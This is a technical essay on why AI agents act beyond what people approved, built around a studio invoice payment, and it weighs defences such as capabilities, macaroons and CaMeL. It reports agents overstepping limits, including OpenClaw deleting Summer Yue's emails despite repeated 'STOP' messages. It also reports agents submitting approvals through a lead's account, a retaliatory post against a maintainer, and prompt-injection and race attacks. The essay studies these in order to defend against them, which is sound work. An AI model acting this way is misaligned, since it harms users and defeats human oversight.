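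Jiang and colleagues define the fault with a function Bind(*a*, *s*), which gives the button or value that action *a* refers to when the page is in state *s*. A race occurs if the page changes from *s*₁ to *s*₂ between the check and the use, and Bind(*a*, *s*₁) differs from Bind(*a*, *s*₂). A new advertisement in an empty corner is not a race, because it changes the page but not the target of the click.

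They tested ten open-source agents on nine pages built for the purpose and five real websites. The cases fall into three groups:

- In five cases the layout changed, for instance when a subscription pop-up covered the link that the agent was about to click.
- In seven cases a value changed, for instance when a ticket went from $500 to $700 after the user had set a limit of $600.
- In two cases something expired, such as a one-time login code.

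Seven agents failed all 14 cases. The other three handled every layout change correctly but failed the remaining nine cases. Those three select a button by its identity in the page's code, while agents that click at screen coordinates hit whatever is now at that spot. Midscene, one of the seven, reads the page's code but still clicks at coordinates. Selecting a button by its identity is like using a file descriptor instead of a file name. It has the same limit, because an agent can click the right button after the price beside it has changed.

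Only some of these failures are gaps between approval and execution. An agent that submits an expired login code gets an error message, and nothing happens that the user did not approve. In two of the real-site cases, the agent had to report a share price or the price of Bitcoin, which change every few seconds, and an out-of-date answer counted as a failure. The ticket and auction cases are closer to the studio's problem, because the agent spends money on terms the user had ruled out.

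To prevent the races, the researchers had the browser record changes to the page's structure, text and element sizes while the model planned. Just before acting, the software checks the record and, if anything has changed, cancels the action and tells the user. They tested this on one of the agents, running each of the 14 cases ten times. Every case triggered a race without the check, and none did with it. A written warning to the model to watch for page updates had no measurable effect. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

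The drop from 100% to 0% is less impressive than it sounds because the page changed in every test case, so software that cancelled every action would also have scored 0%. The check stops the agent after almost any change, including many that leave Bind(*a*, *s*) the same. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary advertisements will cause needless interruptions, but they do not report how often. If users are interrupted several times on every page, they may start to dismiss the warnings.

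A gap of about 0.13 seconds also remains between the check and the click because browsers offer no way to do both in one step. In a further 1,000 trials, the researchers timed page changes to hit that gap. They succeeded twice with a fixed delay and three times with a random one. Neither strategy used information about when the agent had finished planning. Dean and Hu had also relied on attackers being unable to follow the victim's timing, but Borisov and colleagues later found a way to follow it. The test therefore shows that the gap is hard to hit without timing information, but not how often an attacker with better information would succeed.

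### What a long wait does to the odds

These measurements leave out the time a person takes to answer, which is the longest delay in many approvals. If relevant changes happen at random, with an average time *T* between them, the chance of at least one in a window of length *w* is 1 − e^(−*w*/*T*).

| Time between check and action | One relevant change a day | One relevant change a year |
|---|---|---|
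| 1.7 seconds, between two tool calls | 0.002% | 0.000005% |
| 10 minutes, while the manager finishes a phone call | 0.7% | 0.002% |
| 8 hours, while the request waits for the end of the day | 28% | 0.09% |
| 4 days, from Monday to Friday | 98% | 1.1% |

If a record changes once a day on average, it is about 14,000 times as likely to change during an eight-hour wait as during a 1.7-second gap. Cutting that gap to 0.08 seconds, as Lilienthal and Hong did, therefore barely reduces the risk for a payment that has waited all day for approval. Checking the facts again after the manager answers helps far more, because it catches changes made during the eight hours. The risk also depends on how often the facts change. Suppliers seldom switch banks, so the right-hand column is closer to the truth for record 118, but prices and lists of open orders may change many times a day.

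The calculation assumes that changes are unrelated to the approval. This is reasonable for a bookkeeper making a routine correction, but not for a thief. Someone who can edit record 118 and knows that the manager has just approved a payment will edit it then, so their chance of success does not depend on how often records usually change. An eight-hour window doesn't require good timing. A short window is harder to hit, but an attacker may be able to lengthen it, as Borisov and colleagues did, or try many times. At 0.002% per attempt, a million attempts would succeed about twenty times. An attacker can rarely make a manager approve a million payments, but can use a hostile web page to attempt the attack on every agent that visits.

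The agent itself can also make an approval stale. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested five models with LangChain, a framework for building agents. Each model proposed two changes to the same support ticket in one message, and both were approved while the ticket was at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to a new version, so the second approval no longer matched the ticket's state. LangChain still made the second change in all five cases. Its approval component does not recheck the approval or the ticket before running a call, and neither does OpenHands, a framework for coding agents. The second change violated the test's policy, which tied each approval to one version of the ticket, but a different policy could allow it. The mismatch did not depend on chance timing, because the agent's own first change caused it.

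### How many known failures were races

Races are possible and sometimes likely. Faults that vendors have already fixed can help show how much of the gap between approval and execution races explain. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. Each advisory had to name a fixed version, an approval or similar permission, and a lasting effect outside what that permission covered.

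In five of the 17, something changed after the approval. In the other twelve, nothing did.

| What the approval covered | What the product ran | What changed in between |
|---|---|---|
| A script, identified by its file name | The same file with different contents | The script |
| A command | Another program with the same name | The list of folders searched for programs |
| A working folder | A different folder | The link behind the folder's name |
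| An entry for a tool server | The command in that entry after an edit | The entry |
| An action waiting in a queue | The same action under a stricter policy | The policy |
| A command (six cases) | Different or hidden arguments, or another program | Nothing |
| A command or file transfer in one place (three cases) | The same on another machine or in another folder | Nothing |
| A request | The same request with altered environment settings | Nothing |
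| A plugin at one exact version | The latest version on a branch with the same name | Nothing |
| A trusted folder | Scripts belonging to another folder | Nothing |

The vendors' labels support this division. They applied CWE-367, the entry for check-to-use races in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, to four of the five cases with a change and to none of the twelve without one.

For those twelve, running the action immediately after the approval or checking whether anything had changed would not have helped, because the approval never matched the action. Naming the exact object still works because it does not depend on timing. In six of the twelve, the vendor added detail to the approval or the screen, such as the full arguments, the folder or the machine. Most of the other fixes compare what is about to run with what the approval covered. An atomic check would help only if it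 included that comparison, since a check of the program's name alone would pass the wrong arguments however well it was timed.

The proportion of 12 in 17 is not an estimate of how common races are. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw alone, and Santos-Grueiro decided which ones qualified. A language model that applied the same rules independently agreed on 18 of 21 inclusion decisions. Races may also be underrepresented because they are harder to reproduce and report than a fault that occurs every time. They could be more important for payments that wait for hours than for coding agents, which often run a command seconds after approval and so leave little time for a change. But the rules excluded errors in how a product reads a command, which need no change between approval and execution. Including them would probably have lowered the share of races.

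Rashidi treats races as one case of a broader problem, in which a system checks a permission once and then trusts it indefinitely. Other cases include a standing grant that outlives the job it was for and a tool whose description someone checked only when they installed it. The grouping is useful, but it still does not cover an approval that never matched the action.

Rashidi also compares an old flaw in Claude Code to a race. In versions before 1.0.111, the program could run a project's code before the user had accepted the dialog asking whether they trusted the project. The comparison is strained because the code ran before the user had answered, not because something changed after they had checked it. The fix is to make the program wait for the user to accept before it runs the code, since a second check after the answer would come too late.

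*Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes five coding-agent advisories that appeared between 13 and 16 October 2026 and do not fit the race model either. Mistral Vibe and Roo Code checked commands against a list of permitted ones, but the check interpreted them differently from the shell, the program that then ran them. Both products could therefore approve a harmless command automatically and run a harmful one. Junie CLI and ZCode could start programs listed in an untrusted project's settings. Cornelißen notes that neither product asked for approval, so there was none to bypass. In the Python version of Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, a specially written session number could act as a command-line option and start other programs. This affected only applications that accepted session numbers from outsiders.

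None of the five faults requires a change between the check and the action. Mistral Vibe's check misread the command, for example, so the fault would have remained even if the command had run immediately after the check. Santos-Grueiro's rules exclude misread commands and actions that ran without any approval, so the five faults cannot be added to the twelve.

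## When the agent departs from its own approved plan

An agent can also depart from an approved plan when nothing outside it changes and nobody interferes. Suppose the manager approves the plan "check the invoice against the order, pay Lindner, file the receipt". Nobody edits record 118, the invoice contains no hidden instructions, and the harness runs every call as the model wrote it. But the model writes those calls only after the manager approves the plan, and they may differ from what the manager expected.

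### Why a plan does not fix the calls

The model has to turn each of the plan's three steps into calls. To carry out "pay Lindner", it has to choose an account, a date, and whether to pay this invoice alone or with another open one. If each choice has two options, eight different transfers fit that step. "Check the invoice against the order" leaves even more open, because the manager has not said which differences matter. A higher price does, but a misspelled product name probably doesn't.

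The plan also does not bind the model's next call. The model draws each call from a probability distribution that depends on its context, which contains the user's messages, the plan, earlier calls and their results. The plan makes some calls more likely but rules none out. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a plan as "advisory and without enforcement", and suggests that the plan's influence weakens as file contents and error messages fill the context.

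The harness does not enforce the plan either. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that accepting a plan in Claude Code changes the permission mode. If the new mode's rules allow payments, the harness will allow one made before the order check.

### How closely agents follow a plan

Liu and colleagues examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent that repaired software. The standard plan had four phases: find the fault, write a test that reproduces it, fix it, and confirm the fix. In other runs the researchers dropped, added or reordered phases, or gave no plan.

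Each run's score is the geometric mean of three numbers: the share of planned phases the agent performed, the share it performed in the right order, and a measure that falls when the agent adds phases of its own. The score is lenient, since a run that finds the fault, fixes it and stops has skipped half the plan but still scores (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or 0.63.

Compliance varied by model. GPT-5 mini often skipped the test that reproduces the fault on easy problems but followed the plan more closely on hard ones. When the researchers changed the plan to put that test after the fix, Devstral-small still wrote it first. Repeating the plan every five steps raised compliance for one of the four models and helped all four repair more faults. These models are more than a year old, and the plan came from the agent's developers, so no user had approved it.

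Models don't reliably follow even the plans they write themselves. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), three models wrote plans for four sets of tasks and then carried them out one action at a time. A run passed if it contained every planned step in order, even if the agent took other actions in between. On household chores, software repair and one set of web tasks, between 12% and 45% of runs passed, depending on the model. On a second set of web tasks, 42% to 68% passed. Runs with longer plans passed less often. For the household chores, 37% to 50% of runs passed when the plan had four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% passed when it had six or seven.

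Those rates are uncertain because the software that checked the runs agreed only weakly with two human annotators. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with them was 0.31 and 0.34, and their agreement with each other was only 0.35. The annotators read the same plan and the same record of actions but often disagreed about whether the agent had followed the plan, as one would expect if a plan in prose fits many different runs.

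An agent may fail to follow a monitor's advice during the run, just as it may fail to follow its plan. In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026), some departures remained because the agent could not or did not follow the advice.

### Three departures from the invoice plan

Suppose the order is missing from the accounting system, so the agent checks the invoice against Lindner's order confirmation in the mailbox instead. The approval covers this change because the agent still made the check the plan called for, and to do so it only had to read an email it already had permission to read.

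An adaptation can also change the payment. If the invoice lists ten boxes of paper at €40 each and only eight arrived, the agent might pay €320. The plan didn't specify an amount, and the point of checking an invoice is to find such mistakes, so the plan arguably covers the smaller payment. If the manager had approved one exact call for €400.00, the approval would not cover a call for €320, even though it costs the studio less.

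Suppose the agent pays Lindner and then emails the company to ask for a discount on future orders. The manager might welcome this, but the approval does not cover it. A reasonable test is whether the agent needs the extra step to carry out the approved ones. Looking up past payments passes this test because it helps the agent avoid paying twice. The email fails it, and also commits the studio to a conversation with an outsider.

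An agent can also overreach just by reading data. The user study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) counted reading someone's bank activity to help with a trip budget as overreach, along with making an unrequested phone call to an airport.

People may apply this boundary less strictly than models do. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compared how ten models and three student annotators judged the same proposed action after different instructions. For example, an agent proposes moving a meeting after the user has asked it either to "Move Project Sync to 3 PM" or only to review the calendar and report conflicts. When the instruction no longer requested the action, every model's willingness to take it fell by 78 to 100 percentage points, while the annotators' votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%. Three computer-science students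 don't represent users in general, but their votes suggest that some people would accept a helpful extra step, and an agent can let each user decide by asking first.

In the remaining case, the manager adds "don't pay until I've seen the delivery note", but the agent forgets this and pays. The approval does not cover the payment because the manager's condition was not met. The payee and amount are right and "pay Lindner" is in the plan, so software would catch the violation only if the record includes the condition.

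*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of reported incidents, likewise separates failing to follow a constraint from taking an action nobody requested. Another class covers agents that involve people or matters outside the request. In one such case, a maintainer rejected a coding agent's contribution because an AI had written it, and the agent published a post accusing him of discrimination.

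### Summer Yue's inbox

The best-known case of a forgotten restriction happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. She was using the open-source agent OpenClaw on a Mac mini. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old email from other accounts when she asked it to look at one more inbox. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue wrote that she had asked it only to suggest what to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to".

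The agent started deleting email anyway. A screenshot of the conversation shows Yue writing "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and ended the processes. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

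Yue said that the same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces a long conversation with a summary because the model can process only a limited amount of text. By her own diagnosis, the summary left out her instruction. She had also earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but wondered whether she had missed one.

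According to Tom's Hardware, readers told her that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a message containing only the word "stop". If they were right, that message would have halted the program itself, while her longer messages only gave the model more text to consider.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the incident with an open-weight model and a simulated mailbox. They gave the agent a similar restriction, let the conversation grow to about 100,000 tokens (word fragments), and had a model summarise it. They then told the agent to continue, but did not authorise any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before the summary in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails after the summary in 30 of them.

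The restriction survived in only 25 of the 100 summaries. Of the 75 sessions that lost it, 28 (37%) ended in deletions, compared with two of the 25 (8%) that kept it. This supports Yue's explanation, but the missing text isn't the whole cause. When the researchers repeated the restriction in the first message after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

### Why restrictions are lost before goals

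Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that summaries in real coding sessions dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone roughly six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. In a separate test with three rules against cheating, an average of one rule was missing after the first summary and two after the tenth.

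Salle and colleagues point out that an agent can often recover its goal and progress from its files, but a restriction may exist only in the conversation. In the studio, the agent could see from an unpaid invoice in the accounting system that it still had to pay Lindner, but it would find nothing there about waiting for the delivery note.

Where a restriction is stored affects whether an agent still follows it after its context is summarized. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on nine tasks, one of which had a $100 spending limit. No model broke a rule that was still in its context, but after a summary, the models broke the rules in 30% of runs. The summaries were deliberately short, and the rate was lower when the length limit was looser. In a smaller test, summarizing raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rule came from a user's message and by 45 when it came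 from a memory entry. It did not raise them when the rule was in the system message (the developer's instructions), which the harness kept in full.

That casts doubt on OpenClaw's response to the incident. The agent wrote a new rule into its memory file, promising to "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute". The rule can help only if the harness puts it back into the context after each summary. Wang and colleagues tested a similar approach, using a model to collect the user's restrictions in a separate list and attaching the list to every summary. This preserved over 90% of the restrictions, compared with 17% for ordinary summaries. But even when a restriction stays in the context, the model can still violate it unless the harness enforces it.

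### How often agents overstep

Forgetting cannot explain much of the overstepping that Zhang and colleagues measured in their benchmark of task contracts, because each run had a five-minute limit. The overall rate was 19.2%, but it ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of harness, model and reasoning effort. The rate was almost the same with high reasoning effort (19.1%) as with low (19.3%).

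The harness affected how often some models overstepped. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about 14% of runs with two of the harnesses and 18.9% with the third. Of the runs that completed the task, 19.1% also included an unauthorized action. A manager who checks only that Lindner received the money would miss those actions.

The benchmark also shows that overstepping depends little on attackers. Zhang and colleagues compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the source of pressure. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs when hostile text pushed them towards the unauthorized action, and in 23.5% when the pressure was ordinary, such as a misleading setting or a message from a colleague. Training against hostile instructions may explain the difference, though the study did not test this.

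Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs when they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% when they did not. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, effort and type of task. Asking would probably help less in practice, because the simulated user refused every unauthorized action, whereas users of Claude Code and Kiro approve nearly every prompt.

Clear limits seem to help more. Rashidi describes a benchmark in which Claude Code took no unrequested actions when the prompt stated what it was authorized to do, but the rate rose to 17.1% without that statement. In Pochampally's tests, three models were right 97.3% to 100% of the time when a written rule settled whether to act or ask. These were short tests with the rule in view, so they do not contradict the losses after a long conversation.

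Without such a rule, all ten models in *DelegationBench* asked the user less often when they had to do a task than when they judged a proposed action for the same task. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of cases when judging and 4.2% when acting. The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. The judgment test showed the models an action and listed asking for permission as an option, while the practical test required them to devise the action themselves and didn't mention permission. An agent that would correctly answer "should you check first?" may therefore not think to ask itself that question while doing a task.

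### How specific an approved plan should be

If stated limits work better than discretion, the plan could list every call the agent will make. Software could then compare each call with the approved call in the same position and stop at any difference. CaMeL, a research system, applies much of this idea by turning the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside text.

However, a fixed plan can fail when one step depends on the result of an earlier one. If the manager approves "check the order, then pay €400.00" and two boxes turn out to be missing, the agent has to overpay or stop. A looser plan, such as "settle the Lindner invoice", still works in that case, but it lets the agent choose between paying €320, paying nothing, and paying in full while demanding a credit note, even though the manager may strongly prefer one of these.

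Experiments partly support both sides. Liu and colleagues found that an agent could perform worse with a plan that was missing a phase than with no plan. In some repairs, the agent succeeded only without the standard plan, because the plan required a test that the model kept getting wrong.

Oota and colleagues compared fixed plans with plans that the agent could revise after each step. Success rates were higher with revisable plans in seven of the twelve combinations of model and task set and with fixed plans in the other five, though several of the differences were small. All three models did better with revisable plans on household chores, where the agent often has to search for an object before it can use it. In ten of the twelve combinations, holding the agent to a fixed plan worked at least as well as putting a plan in the context and letting the agent act freely.

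But revision complicates approval. On the household chores, agents with revisable plans completed every planned step in every task, while those with fixed plans did so in 54% to 73% of tasks. Oota and colleagues attribute the perfect score to shorter plans, but a plan is also easier to complete if the agent can rewrite it. If the manager approved the original plan, the harness has to compare the payment with that version, not the agent's latest revision.

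Several compromises allow for surprises without leaving everything to the agent. With an invoice for ten boxes of which eight arrived, they work out like this:

| What the manager approves | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| "Pay €400.00 to record 118" | Overpay or stop |
| "Settle the Lindner invoice" | Almost anything that could count as settling it |
| "Pay €400 if all ten boxes came, or €40 for each box if fewer did; otherwise ask" | Pay €320 |
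| "Pay record 118 once, at most €400, by the 30th" | Pay any amount up to €400 |
| "Pay €400, and ask again if the amount, payee or date changes" | Ask about paying €320 |

If the manager approves branches in advance, software can still compare the agent's actions with the plan step by step, because it can check which branch the agent took. Branches suit decisions with few possible outcomes. Three independent yes-or-no findings give eight combinations, and ten give 1,024, so the plan needs a final instruction to ask the manager in any case the branches don't cover. The agent can still miscount the boxes and take the wrong branch. The harness can prevent that only if it reads the number from the delivery record instead of accepting the agent's count.

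Limits on each field are easier to write and check, and a signed grant can include them. They cap the possible loss, but they don't ensure that the agent chooses correctly. A €400 limit blocks a payment of €4,000 and allows one of €320, but it also allows one of €395 that has no justification. Free text, such as the body of an email to Lindner, is hard to limit this way. Limits on single calls can also miss harm that comes from a sequence of permitted steps.

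Requiring the agent to ask again handles surprises, but someone has to decide which changes are material. Leaving this to the model is risky because some models rarely asked in *DelegationBench* when they had to act. The harness can instead require approval for a fixed list of changes, such as a new payee, a higher amount, a message to an outsider or a deletion. A long list will produce many prompts about harmless changes, which adds to approval fatigue.

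It seems best for the studio to approve one payment of up to €400 to a fixed payee, let the agent read the order and delivery records freely, and require it to ask again before doing anything else that changes data or reaches an outsider. A condition such as waiting for the delivery note should also be a rule in the harness, where it can't be lost in a summary.

The agent must not be able to record the manager's answer itself. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Dhruv et al., 2026) describes a process in which each stage of a coding job can start only after a person has approved the previous one. It also cites a twelve-week study of a financial technology startup that required someone other than the author to approve each change to its main code. Of the 263 changes merged under this rule, 71 had only an approval that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account.

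## Confused deputies and capabilities

Someone outside the studio wrote the Lindner invoice, and the agent that reads it has access to the studio's bank account. If hidden text in the invoice leads the agent to pay a stranger, the stranger has used the studio's authority without stealing a password. Security researchers call a program in the agent's position a confused deputy. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a fault at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s.

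### The compiler that erased the billing records

Tymshare's customers shared one compiler. A customer who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics in a file called STAT, in a directory called SYSX. The staff gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory so that it could write to STAT.

The company kept its billing records in the same directory, in a file called BILL. One customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a licence for the directory. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

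The licence was too broad, but narrowing it would not have been enough. If the licence had covered only STAT, a customer could still have named STAT and erased the statistics. Later papers often simplify the story by making the billing file one the compiler is supposed to write, and the same attack works in that version.

Hardy considered having the compiler check the output file's name but found no good rule. Customers had legitimate reasons to send output to other directories, and some people were entitled to write in SYSX. A ban on the name BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed. The code that saved the output was correct until the staff added the licence.

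The underlying problem was that the compiler acted with authority from two sources. It wrote the debugging output on the customer's behalf and the statistics on Tymshare's, but a request to open a file contained only a name. The compiler could not specify which authority to use, and the operating system allowed the request if either was sufficient. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it, and compares it to a door that opens automatically, without a key, for anyone entitled to enter.

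Unlike a check-to-use race, this failure doesn't require a delay between the check and the use. BILL referred to the billing file throughout, and the result would have been the same if the operating system had checked the licence and opened the file in one atomic step. The operating system correctly determined that the compiler could write to BILL, but the customer had chosen the file.

Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities. Some programs soon needed more than two, and things other than files also needed protection. Unix's `access` call was a similar fix, and it led to the race described earlier.

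### An agent that reads strangers' text

An agent with the studio's bank login resembles the compiler. The login gives it broad authority, and the invoice can supply the payee, as the customer supplied the file name. If the manager has approved all payments for the afternoon, that approval covers even a payment to a stranger.

The agent is also harder to protect than the compiler, which received the customer's choice in a field meant for a file name. A language model receives the manager's request and the invoice as one sequence of tokens, with no enforced boundary between instructions and data. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). He argues that programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy but can only reduce the risk and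 damage with a model.

David C recommends that a model have only a person's privileges while it processes that person's text. A model reading Lindner's invoice could then do only what Lindner may do, which doesn't include spending the studio's money. Some other component would have to make the payment, and it would still need the amount from the invoice.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports how often 27 models attempted an unauthorized action when hostile text presented it as part of the user's task. The average was 60.3% for 12 cheaper models and 18.9% for 15 flagship models, and individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. These figures count attempts in a sandbox, where nothing harmful could run.

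Whether an attempt does damage depends on the software that receives the call. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public source code of three products for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can use. By default, none of them checks the values in a call against a policy and rejects any that no rule permits. Stripe's toolkit can limit the agent to certain kinds of action, but within those limits it forwards the amount and customer the model supplied.

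In a demonstration with a simulated payment service, LangChain ran a call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. This shows that a developer who relies on LangChain's defaults leaves the choice of account to the model. It does not show that any particular product is vulnerable, because developers can add their own checks.

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, checks each call against human-written lists and limits. It refuses tools and accounts that are not listed, amounts above a ceiling, and certain calls that lack a key for detecting repeats. ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it and all 29 unauthorized calls from a model that could see why earlier ones had failed. It also allowed ten legitimate calls. The prepared attempts had exposed a fault in an earlier version, which accepted NaN ("not a number") as an amount because NaN never counts as greater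 than the ceiling.

The tests show that ScopeGate enforces its lists, but not that the lists are right. If no model helps write the list, hidden text cannot add an account to it. But if the list contains all the studio's suppliers, hidden text could still redirect Lindner's €400 to another supplier.

In this paper, "capability" means a tool that the agent can use, so a capability gate is a setting that controls whether a tool such as "make a payment" is available to the agent. The older meaning in computer security is much narrower, because a capability for a payment would also specify who may receive the money.

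### A name that carries its own permission

In the older sense, a capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits stated uses of it. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn proposed capabilities in 1966 for computers that ran several people's programs at once.

In Hardy's solution, the compiler saves statistics using its own capability for STAT and saves debugging output using a capability that the customer passes in. A customer who isn't allowed to write to BILL has no capability for that file to pass in, and knowing the file's name is no longer enough to open it.

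Many systems instead keep an access control list for each file, recording who may use it. Miller and colleagues argue that lists and capabilities are not equivalent, though both can describe the same permissions and programmers often treated them as interchangeable. With lists, a program names a file and the system looks up the permission separately, so one person's choice of file can be combined with another's authority. With capabilities, nobody can designate a file without also supplying the authority to use it. A Unix file descriptor is close to a capability.

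A program can also delegate a capability to another program. In an object-capability system, capabilities are references between pieces of running software, and messages travel only along them. Alice can give Bob access to Carol only if Alice already has access to both. If the studio's agent has no reference to another agent, it cannot pass its payment capability to that agent, even if the invoice contains instructions to do so.

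The holder of a capability can weaken it before passing it on, which is known as attenuation. For example, a small program could have full access to the studio's bank account but forward only payments to Lindner of up to €400. The agent would receive a reference to that program and have no other way to reach the account.

Revocation works in a similar way. Alice gives Bob a reference to a forwarder that passes his messages to Carol, and keeps a switch that turns the forwarder off. When she uses it, Bob's reference stops working, as does any copy he has given to someone else. Miller and colleagues use this design, which dates from 1974, to rebut the common belief that capabilities cannot be revoked.

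These guarantees require a system that keeps capabilities separate from ordinary data. An agent and a payment service usually run on different machines, so a capability has to travel between them as a string that anyone who sees it can copy. Macaroons, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced in 2014, are strings of this kind with built-in restrictions called caveats. A payment macaroon with two caveats could contain a chain of HMAC codes:

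- s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "payee is Lindner")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "at most €400")

The payment service holds the secret key k and gives the manager's software the identifier and s₀. That software adds the two caveats and passes the agent the identifier, both caveats and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. The agent can add a third caveat by using s₂ as the next key. To remove a caveat, it would need s₀ or s₁, which it cannot compute from s₂. When the agent requests a payment, the service recomputes the chain from k and checks that the request meets every caveat.

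A caveat can also require another service to confirm a condition, such as the accounting system confirming that the order is still open. Anyone who steals a macaroon can still use it within its caveats, so the harness should keep it out of the text that the model reads and writes.

### The Lindner payment with a capability

Suppose the manager's click on Approve creates a capability to pay Lindner up to €400 in total, and the agent has no other access to the bank.

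| What happens | With the studio's bank login | With the Lindner capability |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text asks for a payment to a stranger | The agent can make it | The agent cannot make it |
| The invoice asks for €4,000 | The agent can pay it | The service refuses |
| The invoice asks for €400, but Lindner is owed €320 | The agent can overpay | The agent can overpay |
| The agent pays €400 twice | Lindner receives €800 | The service refuses the second payment |
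| Someone edits the account in record 118 | The stranger receives the money | The stranger receives it only if the capability names the record and not the account number |
| The manager cancels the order | The agent can still pay | The agent can still pay, unless someone revokes the capability |

The capability reduces the possible loss from the studio's whole balance to €400, even if the invoice completely misleads the model. The manager also doesn't have to write a policy, because software can take the payee and amount from the approved call.

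This protection disappears if the agent also keeps the bank login. Hardy observed that some systems added capabilities to older permission mechanisms and ended up with the disadvantages of both. For the studio, adopting capabilities therefore mainly means removing the agent's other ways to access the money.

### Writing the program before reading the invoice

A payment capability does not prevent the invoice from influencing how the agent uses it. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, limits that influence by having one model plan the task and another read the invoice. It builds on a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison. According to Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, it works in these steps:

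1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no outside text, and writes a short program.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a value from outside text, a quarantined model that has no tools reads the text and returns the value. The privileged model never sees it.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their tags.
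5. Before a tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with a policy. It can then allow the call, refuse it or ask the user.

CaMeL's name is short for "capabilities for machine learning", and its capabilities are these tags. They describe data and do not by themselves give access to a bank account. For the studio, the program might be:

```
invoice = read_attachment(sender="Lindner Paper")
total = quarantined_model("Find the total due", invoice)
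pay(payee=supplier_118, amount=total)
```

Hidden text in the invoice cannot add a second payment, because the program is written before the quarantined model reads the text. It also cannot change the payee in the last line. It can change `total`, but the tag shows that this value came from the invoice. A policy could allow amounts of up to €400 from invoices and require the manager's approval for anything higher.

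CaMeL is secure in tests but often fails to finish the task. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports testing CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's released code to run it, which may have affected the result.

CaMeL's policies account for some of its loss in task completion. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks halves when its policy checks are on. With the checks off, the program stays fixed, but nothing prevents the invoice from setting `total` to €4,000.

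Garby and colleagues also found that the tags can miss one value's influence on another. Suppose a program starts with a variable set to "yes" and changes it to "no" if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. The researchers built a programming language for agents that tracks such influences, with a computer-checked proof. On the banking tasks, an agent written in it performed about as well as CaMeL did without policy checks and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

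CaMeL checks the program while it runs, because some facts are unknown until a tool call. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds a check of the whole program before it starts.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent gives work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents that each used CaMeL. The first two treated text from a database as untrusted data, but the third received the same text as part of its instructions. It then sent job applicants' details to an outsider, even though each agent had followed its own program.

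On the paper's benchmark, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and in 0.2% when each agent used it separately. A version that sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels reduced the rate to 0.0%. That average improvement is small, but the separate channels restore a guarantee that the three-agent attack had broken. Agents also complete fewer tasks with separate channels, though the drop is smaller for the strongest models.

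Fixing the program in advance is harder when an agent operates a screen, because the planner has to anticipate what will appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found that such programs contained about 40 branches on average, compared with four on AgentDojo. Their version of CaMeL kept up to 57% of frontier models' performance on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks.

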